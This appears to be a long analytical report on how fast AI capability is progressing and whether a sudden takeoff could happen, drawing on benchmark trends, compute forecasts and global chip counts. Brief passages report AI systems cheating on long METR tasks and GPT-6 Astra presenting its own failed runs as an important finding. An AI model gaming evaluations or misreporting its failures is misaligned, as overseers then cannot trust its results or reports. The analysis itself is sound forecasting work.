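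The evidence for the acceleration is good but not uniform. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported it on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, where a single straight line fit the results best. Models get only five attempts at that test and no outside tools, which may be why recent reinforcement learning helped less. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress on the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Either the estimated date is imprecise or something besides reasoning contributed to the acceleration.

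### Was Claude Fable 5.2 a jump?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the record should have risen by less than 3 points in that time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score notable and above what the trend predicted, but also "just one data point".

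At the recent rate, five points is a little over four months of progress, while ten years of progress would be 140 points. The surprise is also within the normal scatter of releases. Epoch AI's trend gives a 90 percent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record holder in mid-November, and Fable 5.2 is just inside the top edge. Individual scores are uncertain too. Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 159 to 166, which is wider than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. Because companies release new models every few months, the record always moves in steps, even if the technology improves every day.

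A change in speed is more plausible than a jump. Astra was already about 3.5 points above the trend line, and two record holders in a row above it are less likely to be chance than one. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose 11.5 points, a rate of about 27 points a year, roughly twice the trend. But anyone who chooses a period after seeing the scores can find a fast stretch, so several more releases would have to stay above the old line to make a strong case that the speed has changed. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method in November, but Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved the scores of models better than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

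### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against task length. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model often finishes in much less than two hours.

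Time horizons have grown exponentially. In its January 2026 revision, which used a larger set of tasks, METR estimated that they doubled about every 196 days over the whole record. Growth has been faster since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary on a technology site, reports METR's October 2026 estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, with a range of 5-fold to 11-fold across the interval.

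In its first paper on the subject, in March 2025, METR also tried a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity on a definite date, which is roughly how a runaway feedback loop would look. The exponential curve fitted much better. But that result predates the newest models, which METR has had trouble measuring. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Cheating is another problem with long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

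*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing how quickly horizons grow. The result would be less secure if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

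Larger training runs have not produced obvious breaks in this record either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got much bigger training runs to work well. Companies did expand both, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of only about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

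In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

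### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* gives a starting estimate of how likely sudden jumps are, based on other technologies. It covered historical measurements for 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It counted a new record as a discontinuity if the record equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large one if it equaled more than a hundred.

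About a third of the trends contained at least one large, well-supported jump, and about half contained a jump of some kind. Ten events produced the large jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and the 1987 discovery of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures than any before. The first nuclear weapons produced the most extreme jump, increasing explosive energy per kilogram by the equivalent of roughly 7,000 years of earlier progress.

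Those shares are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that people suspected of jumping. Even so, each trend had only about one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of a large jump in AI would be about 0.1 percent a year. Counting by records instead gives a much higher estimate. About 1.4 percent of new measurements in a trend were large jumps, and new models have broken the ECI record about seven times a year since September 2024, which would make the yearly chance about 10 percent. That figure is probably much too high, since frequent small records leave less room for a big one. But these two reasonable ways of counting differ a hundredfold, so the historical cases constrain a forecast only loosely.

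The main objection to using these trends at all is that AI can help to improve itself. None of them involved a technology that does its own research, so they could not have shown what happens when one does. Some evidence now suggests that this is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main finding: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase is probably due to AI's own contribution. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

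The public record fits a smaller acceleration. The best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year between early March 2024 and October 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5.2, an increase of nearly half. This comparison covers all companies, not just Anthropic, and depends heavily on Fable 5.2's score.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the historical rate as an upper limit. It supports acceleration better than it supports a single leap, because a feedback loop works through many successive improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the assessment makes him expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but only moderately raises his estimate of the chance that runaway progress would follow.

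### Smooth indices and uneven effects

Ability in a particular field can jump abruptly while the overall index rises steadily. In April 2025, o4-mini failed most FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. Over those 17 months, the ECI rose from 146 for o4-mini to 169 for Astra, only slightly faster than its usual pace.

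The formula behind the index allows scores on single benchmarks to jump while the index rises steadily. If s is 0.3, a model 10 points below a benchmark's difficulty scores about 5 percent, and one 10 points above it scores about 95 percent. If models gain 14 points a year, they cover that range in about 17 months. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty, scores are always rising quickly on some and barely changing on others, and the index averages over them.

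Open problems in mathematics are a harsher test, since a proof with a gap doesn't solve the problem. AI systems solved a series of long-standing problems in 2026, after years of contributing almost nothing to them. Mathematicians had already solved the problems they could, so many of the remaining ones may have been only slightly too hard for them. If so, a modest gain in AI's ability could have made many of these problems solvable at once. The same could happen in other fields where experts have already solved the easier problems and a computer can check the answer.

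A new model can also improve a lot at one thing while getting worse at another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a false answer 51 percent of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 92 percent for Sol. But Astra was only modestly more accurate, and Sol still produced better-presented documents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) applied an employee standard to both models' work on Epoch AI's own tasks, and both fell short.

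Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the choice of scale. The two main measures are ECI points and the time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work. At current rates, a rise of 5 ECI points takes about as long as one doubling of the time horizon. Progress since September 2024 is a straight line when plotted in ECI points, but a curve that gets steeper every month when plotted in hours.

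Lewis's objection equally weakens the case for smooth progress and the case for a jump. Measurements in natural units, such as the number of days a piece of AI research takes, would be more useful for judging a takeoff. They would also show whether the judgement that models still lack is slowing the rest of the work. If it is, a further improvement in judgement could speed up research far more than earlier gains of the same number of ECI points did.

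## How much compute would a human-level system need?

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon has a threshold for human level. Forecasters have instead tried to estimate how much training compute a human-level system would need, then used the growth rate of compute to calculate how long it would take to get there. Their compute estimates range from 10^24 FLOP, which developers passed in 2022, to 10^41 FLOP, far more than any company could pay for today. Davidson's model also estimates how much more compute AI would need to go from doing some of people's work to doing all of it, which bears directly on takeoff speed.

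### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is the only known system with human-level ability. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked what computing speed would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it.

He gives most weight to counting the brain's signals. Roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the connections between nerve cells every second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

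The brain's energy use gives a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, a result from physics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

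He also estimated the compute for the whole brain by scaling up from parts of the visual system that computers can already imitate. He trusts these figures less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. The last method, which he discusses only briefly, compares how much information moves inside brains and computers.

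Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for a human-level system, and puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers.

A single H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. In 2020, matching that speed took ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, at about $10,000 each. Comparing chips to a human-level system by speed alone leaves out memory and the compute needed to train the system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

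The simplest way to get a training figure is to treat growing up as the brain's training run. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A year later, GPT-4 used about 20 times the estimate for the human brain's lifetime compute. Using Carlsmith's main range for the brain, that lifetime estimate runs from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 3 passed the top of the range in 2025. None of these models could do everything an educated adult can.

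The calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, and it assumes that software learns as efficiently as a child, which today's software doesn't. A person who read 3.5 words a second for 32 years without sleeping would read about 3.5 billion words. DeepSeek-V3 trained on roughly 3,000 times as many.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for such differences in a long draft report in 2020. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", by which she meant a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it ran. She didn't trust any single comparison with biology, so she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these medians, all for the algorithms of 2020:

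| Anchor | What it takes as the training run | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
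| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six are much too low.

Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple calculation. She adjusted the figure upwards because she thought human designs usually do worse than nature's. *Open Thread 422*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes her as assuming they do about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse, which would account for more than half of the difference on a log scale. She also argued that if the simple calculation were right, the largest systems of the time would already have had a good chance of being transformative.

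The evolution anchor treats evolution as a blind search that had to run every animal's nervous system to find ours. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons first evolved about 600 million years (2 × 10^16 seconds) ago, her median estimate implies about 5,000 FLOP/s for each animal. An engineer who adjusts parameters deliberately should need much less compute, so the estimate is most useful as an upper limit.

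Most of the weight is on the three anchors in the middle, which scale up an ordinary neural network until it does as much computation per second of experience as the brain. They differ in the horizon, which is how much experience the model needs before a developer can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while running a company may take years. The compute is

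FLOP per second of experience × horizon × number of training examples,

and each move to a longer horizon raises Cotra's median about 300-fold. She named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

To convert estimates of required compute into dates, Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would eventually level off at 1 percent of the richest country's output. She estimated an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with a median of 2052.

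In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median around 2040. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, she now thought short-horizon training might be enough, and the field had moved faster than she expected. Possible regulation and the size of the investments needed kept her from shortening her timelines further.

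The dates were late mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes John Crox's comparison of the forecast's inputs with what happened from 2020 to 2025. Cotra's combined rates implied that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve about 30 percent a year and they improved about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of how quickly researchers had cut the compute needed to match an image-recognition network from 2012. Matching that network was an easy target by 2020, and efficiency improves faster on hard targets.

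The medium-horizon anchor is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, it would reach the anchor in 20 years, in 2040, while growth of 10.7 times a year would get there in under 11 years, in 2031. An error of that size in the growth rate would therefore move the date by nine years, whereas a tenfold error in the compute requirement would move the 2031 date by only about a year.

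Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other main inputs. Alexander notes that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had earlier spotted that she used single values for the growth rates when she should have used ranges, and so gave early dates too low a probability.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "the trick that never works", consists of imagined arguments with forecasters. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that computers would reach strong AI in about 2010.

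Yudkowsky argues that we can infer almost nothing about how much computation an AI needs from how much the brain uses, because the two use it in different ways. Averaging six anchors doesn't help if none of them is related to the answer. He also expects researchers to find a method that needs less compute before anyone has enough to run the more demanding one, so a forecast that assumes the method won't change will tend to give too late a date.

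*Bio Anchors*, a page of extracts from the debate, includes Yudkowsky's challenge to explain how anyone could play professional-level Go with 2006 technology and only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a champion in 2016. The compute requirement would fall by that much in a decade if it halved three or four times, which is about the rate Cotra assumed. Researchers had barely begun to train deep networks in 2006, so the methods of the time would surely have needed far more compute than that, if they could have worked at all.

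Defenders of the report answered that it was meant to set an upper bound on the date, not to pinpoint it. If the brute-force path becomes affordable around 2050, a cleverer path can only bring the date forward. That defence is sound, but an upper bound gives little information about when a human-level system will arrive, and many readers took the median as a forecast.

Events since then partly support both sides. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, records that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously, and dates near 2030 now look far more reasonable than 2052. He was also right about algorithms. But the new paradigm he expected had not, in Alexander's judgement, arrived by early 2026, and progress came from scaling up neural networks, as Cotra had assumed. Reasoning models are the hardest to classify. They roughly doubled the ability gained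 from each tenfold increase in compute, the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind, but they are still large neural networks that developers train in much the same way.

Alexander also defends the anchors by pointing out that the extreme ones roughly cancel, and that a model that keeps only the most plausible one gives almost the same dates. This makes the result less sensitive to the odder anchors, but it also means five of the six added very little information.

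### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu introduced in 2023, estimates the compute needed without using the brain as a reference. They reason that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model can replace the expert, at least where the product is text. A scaling law should then give the compute needed to make the two indistinguishable.

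Imagine a perfect judge, who knows exactly how likely a person is to write each token and how likely the model is to write it. The judge reads a human text and has to decide which of the two wrote it. On average, each token gives the judge an amount of evidence equal to the model's reducible error, the part of its prediction error that more compute can remove. Moving from even odds to 90 percent certainty takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence, so

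tokens needed ≈ 2.2 ÷ reducible error.

The formula that depends on compute alone gives a reducible error of 0.07 for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A perfect judge would identify the model's text after about 31 tokens, or two sentences.

Real readers are much slower. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human expert needs than the perfect judge does. To estimate a requirement, they choose a length of work that the model has to imitate, divide it by the slowdown and work back through the scaling law. For a research paper of 10,000 tokens, the same formula gives:

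| Slowdown of a human judge | Training compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None (perfect judge) | 10^43 |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^36 |
| 50 times | 10^32 |
| 100 times | 2 × 10^30 |

Because reducible error shrinks so slowly as compute grows, every tenfold change in the slowdown, or in the length of the work, changes the compute estimate by about 6.5 orders of magnitude (1 ÷ 0.155). The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slowdown, a property of human readers that nobody has measured well. The scaling law also has to hold at thousands of times the compute of the largest run, or more, where a tiny mistake in its constants could be as large as the remaining reducible error.

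The method is meant to give an upper bound. A system might do the work well even if readers could tell its writing from a human's, so human-level ability could come with much less compute. The bound itself depends on Barnett and Besiroglu's assumption that, over a long enough document, a model can keep fooling an expert only by getting the substance right. That assumption may be wrong, because a published paper doesn't record the failed experiments behind it, and a model could learn to write a convincing paper without being able to do the research.

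### Davidson's model

Davidson's study starts from Cotra's framework and adds AI systems that speed up AI research before they reach human level. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *Ajeya Cotra*, another page of extracts from Alexander's blog, reports that Cotra moved her own date to 2040 partly because she found Davidson's argument persuasive.

In Davidson's model, the training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks. His central value is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20 percent of those tasks, and he calls the difference between the two compute requirements the effective FLOP gap. His central value for the gap is four orders of magnitude, so AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks needs 10^32 FLOP.

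Ignoring any speed-up from AI, the time between the two lines is

takeoff time = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ growth in orders of magnitude per year.

Effective compute has recently grown about 15 times a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a takeoff spanning four orders of magnitude would last about 3.3 years. If the compute requirement were 10^33 or 10^39, the takeoff would start earlier or later, but it would last just as long if growth stayed the same.

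The gap, by contrast, matters a great deal. The second column of times below uses 50-fold growth per year, which follows from Ho's higher estimate of software progress.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | At 15 times a year | At 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 20 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 3.5 months |

At the lower rate, the takeoff would last a week only if AI that does all cognitive work needed just about 5 percent more effective compute than AI that does a fifth of it.

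AI's contribution to AI research shortens these times. Of the 1.2 orders of magnitude gained each year, about 0.7 come from compute and 0.5 from algorithms. If AI made algorithms improve four times as fast from the midpoint of a gap of four orders of magnitude, growth would rise to 0.7 + 2.0 = 2.7 orders of magnitude a year. The second half would then take 9 months instead of 20, and the total would fall from 3.3 years to 2.4. If spending grew more slowly, so that compute only doubled each year, and algorithms kept their current pace, the same gap would take about five years.

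Nobody can measure the gap yet. One argument that it is narrow is that a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, which suggests that a modest increase in computation can make an enormous difference. But the gap could be wider for AI, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for the tasks people do at work, while developers train AI for every task they can sell. AI should therefore learn the easier tasks long before the hardest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which came out four years earlier. Davidson's central estimate of the gap is smaller than that increase, which took models from barely writing coherent text to being able to pass professional exams.

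### AI on real work in 2026

The models that solved long-standing mathematical problems in 2026 probably took no more than about 10^27 FLOP to train. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that they often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games.

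Epoch AI has tested whether such models could do its staff's jobs. In February 2026 Ho gave AI agents tasks from his job, and they failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the idea in *We tried to automate Epoch*, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas. *The Epoch Brief* lists these areas as graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the background information a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help.

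Staff graded the work by the standard they apply to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Only a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand a task over to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating 65 percent as two-thirds of the way to that point, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

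The models did well at coding and data analysis and badly at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of its runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 put so much into the chart that its point was lost. But the researchers had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

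All six models Hong tested in November also fell short, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The test has only eleven tasks, all from one research institute, so it can't represent the economy. It is also demanding, since a new employee would normally get comments on a first draft. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, though, it measures whether anyone could stop checking the work. Mollick (2026) reaches a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on using the model. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with important gaps in many kinds of work.

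Results are also mixed for AI research, the work that matters most for a takeoff. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new test. But AI can already help a lot without automating the work. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear score, so the gain on open-ended research may be smaller.

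### The four estimates against that record

The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP was too low as a training requirement. Models have been trained with a thousand times as much, using much better algorithms than in 2020, and still can't replace Epoch AI's staff. Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed to run a mind has held up better. Suppose a model uses 500 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second. It does 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 50 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within his range and a twentieth of his central figure. When a system running at that speed can prove hard theorems, it is difficult to argue that human-level thought needs vastly more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

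To compare today's models with Cotra's anchors, we need to convert the models' training compute into 2020 terms. If algorithms have become 3 times as efficient each year, 10^27 FLOP today is equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP in 2020. At Ho's estimate of 10 times a year, it is equivalent to 10^33. The best models have passed the lifetime anchor at either rate, and at the higher rate they have also passed the short-horizon anchor and reached the genome anchor. The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra gives the most weight, is less than four years away at the slower rate and about ten months away at the faster one.

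The day-long software tasks are also evidence about the horizon, Cotra's largest uncertainty. A working day is about 30,000 seconds, well inside her medium range, yet on the lower conversion the models that can do these tasks have used less than a ten-thousandth of the medium-horizon compute. Skills learned from short feedback seem to carry over to much longer work, at least where the result is easy to check. The work the models still fail at mostly has slow or vague feedback, so the longer horizons may still matter for that kind of work.

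Epoch AI's Direct Approach has not been refuted, mainly because it gives only an upper bound on the compute needed. If a human expert needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a person's, the scaling law implies that the expert could identify a 10^27 FLOP model after about 1,600 tokens, which is shorter than a typical research paper. Models have solved famous problems anyway. They learned much of their mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct proof whether or not it reads like a person's, so prediction error on human text is no longer a good measure of what they can do. The bound could still be about right for work that can only be judged by a human reader.

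In Davidson's model, whether a takeoff has begun depends on how the best models' training compute is converted to 2020 terms. If it converts to 10^30 FLOP, these models are two orders of magnitude short of his 20 percent automation threshold, and full automation is about five years away. If it converts to 10^33 FLOP, they crossed the threshold some time ago, and full automation is less than two years away. Crox reran the model with measured growth rates and got AGI in 2030, which falls between these two estimates.

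We can't yet tell from observation which of them is right, because nobody has measured what share of cognitive work AI could readily take over. Epoch AI handed over one of twelve tasks, about 8 percent, but that figure counts tasks at a single institute and ignores their economic value. Epoch AI has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Repeating those ratings with every new generation of models would show how quickly the remaining tasks are automated, and so give a first direct estimate of the gap for the kind of work that drives a takeoff.

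If models that can prove theorems can't yet be trusted to design a chart, then different tasks need very different amounts of effective compute, and full automation should come years after partial automation. But if weak judgement caused most of the failures in Epoch AI's test, the last part of the gap between partial and full automation could be much narrower than the spread of today's scores suggests.

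## Could a training run suddenly leap far beyond the trend?

If full automation needs only ten or a hundred times as much effective compute as partial automation, a developer could in principle go from partial to full automation in one training run. That run would need far more chips than anyone has yet used for a single model. The number of available chips limits how large a run could be at short notice, and outsiders can count chips more reliably than they can estimate the compute behind a secretive company's models.

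### How many chips there are

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and other evidence that it holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, comes next with 1.02 million, and the five largest sites together have about 4.9 million.

The world total is harder to estimate. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on whether chips take six months or three to go from sale to use. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 percent of those running. Most of the underlying sales estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves out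 smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

The stock tripled in 2025, so sales that year came to about 13 million H100-equivalents. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, report that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, sales in 2026 would total about 33 million, and around 40 million H100-equivalents should be running now, allowing three months for installation.

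Two rough checks support that figure. The first uses chip shipments. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports how much Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Those 2 million H100-equivalents are a little under a quarter of the roughly 9 million that the estimate implies for the quarter, which is close to Google's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about a quarter. The second check uses electricity. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44 percent of global AI compute. It now covers 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts, enough for about 16 million H100-equivalents at roughly 1,000 per megawatt. If these sites also hold about 44 percent of the total, that suggests a world total of around 36 million.

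### The largest run on existing chips

At 40 percent of its 8-bit peak, an H100 running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, delivers

1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP,

and half as much with 16-bit numbers. The table multiplies this by several stocks of chips and compares the results with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the outside guess for the biggest flagship models of early 2026. The first and third chip counts are Epoch AI's. The others are extrapolations, and the rest is simple arithmetic, not anyone's published forecast. OpenAI's figure assumes that its computing power quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years.

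| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days (16-bit to 8-bit) | Multiple of 1.3 × 10^27 | Years of growth at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 4.5 × 10^27 to 9 × 10^27 | 3.5 to 7 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| All of OpenAI's, end of 2026 | 7 million | 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^28 | 17 to 33 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| All running chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 5 × 10^28 to 10 × 10^28 | 38 to 76 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
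| All running chips, end of 2026 | 40 million | 1.2 × 10^29 to 2.5 × 10^29 | 95 to 190 | 2.8 to 3.3 |

The guess of 1.3 × 10^27 assumed 8-bit arithmetic, so the higher figure in each range is the fairer comparison. A run on all of Colossus 2 would be seven times as large as the flagship runs of early 2026, but ordinary growth since then would have brought the largest run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could roughly double that, which would put its owner less than six months ahead of the trend.

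Even a training run on every AI chip in the world would bring forward only a little over three years of growth. Ten years of growth at 5 times a year is almost a 10-million-fold increase, so no run on existing chips could come close to the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in other technologies. Past record-setting runs have also stayed fairly close to the trend. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came out 14 months earlier, compared with the sevenfold increase expected from the trend.

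The gain in ability would be smaller still, because extra chips don't bring better algorithms. Effective compute has recently grown about 15 times a year, so a 190-fold increase in FLOP would equal just under two years of overall progress. The sevenfold increase from filling Colossus 2 would equal less than nine months.

Two years of progress in three months could still matter a great deal. If Davidson's gap between partial and full automation is two orders of magnitude, a single training run on all the world's chips would cross it. If the gap is one and a half orders of magnitude, a run on OpenAI's whole fleet would be enough.

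### What stands in the way

Nearly all of these chips are already in use for other work. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving its products in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). To use all of its chips for one run, it would have to cut off around a billion users for three months and stop its own experiments. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Even Colossus 2 is shared by SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

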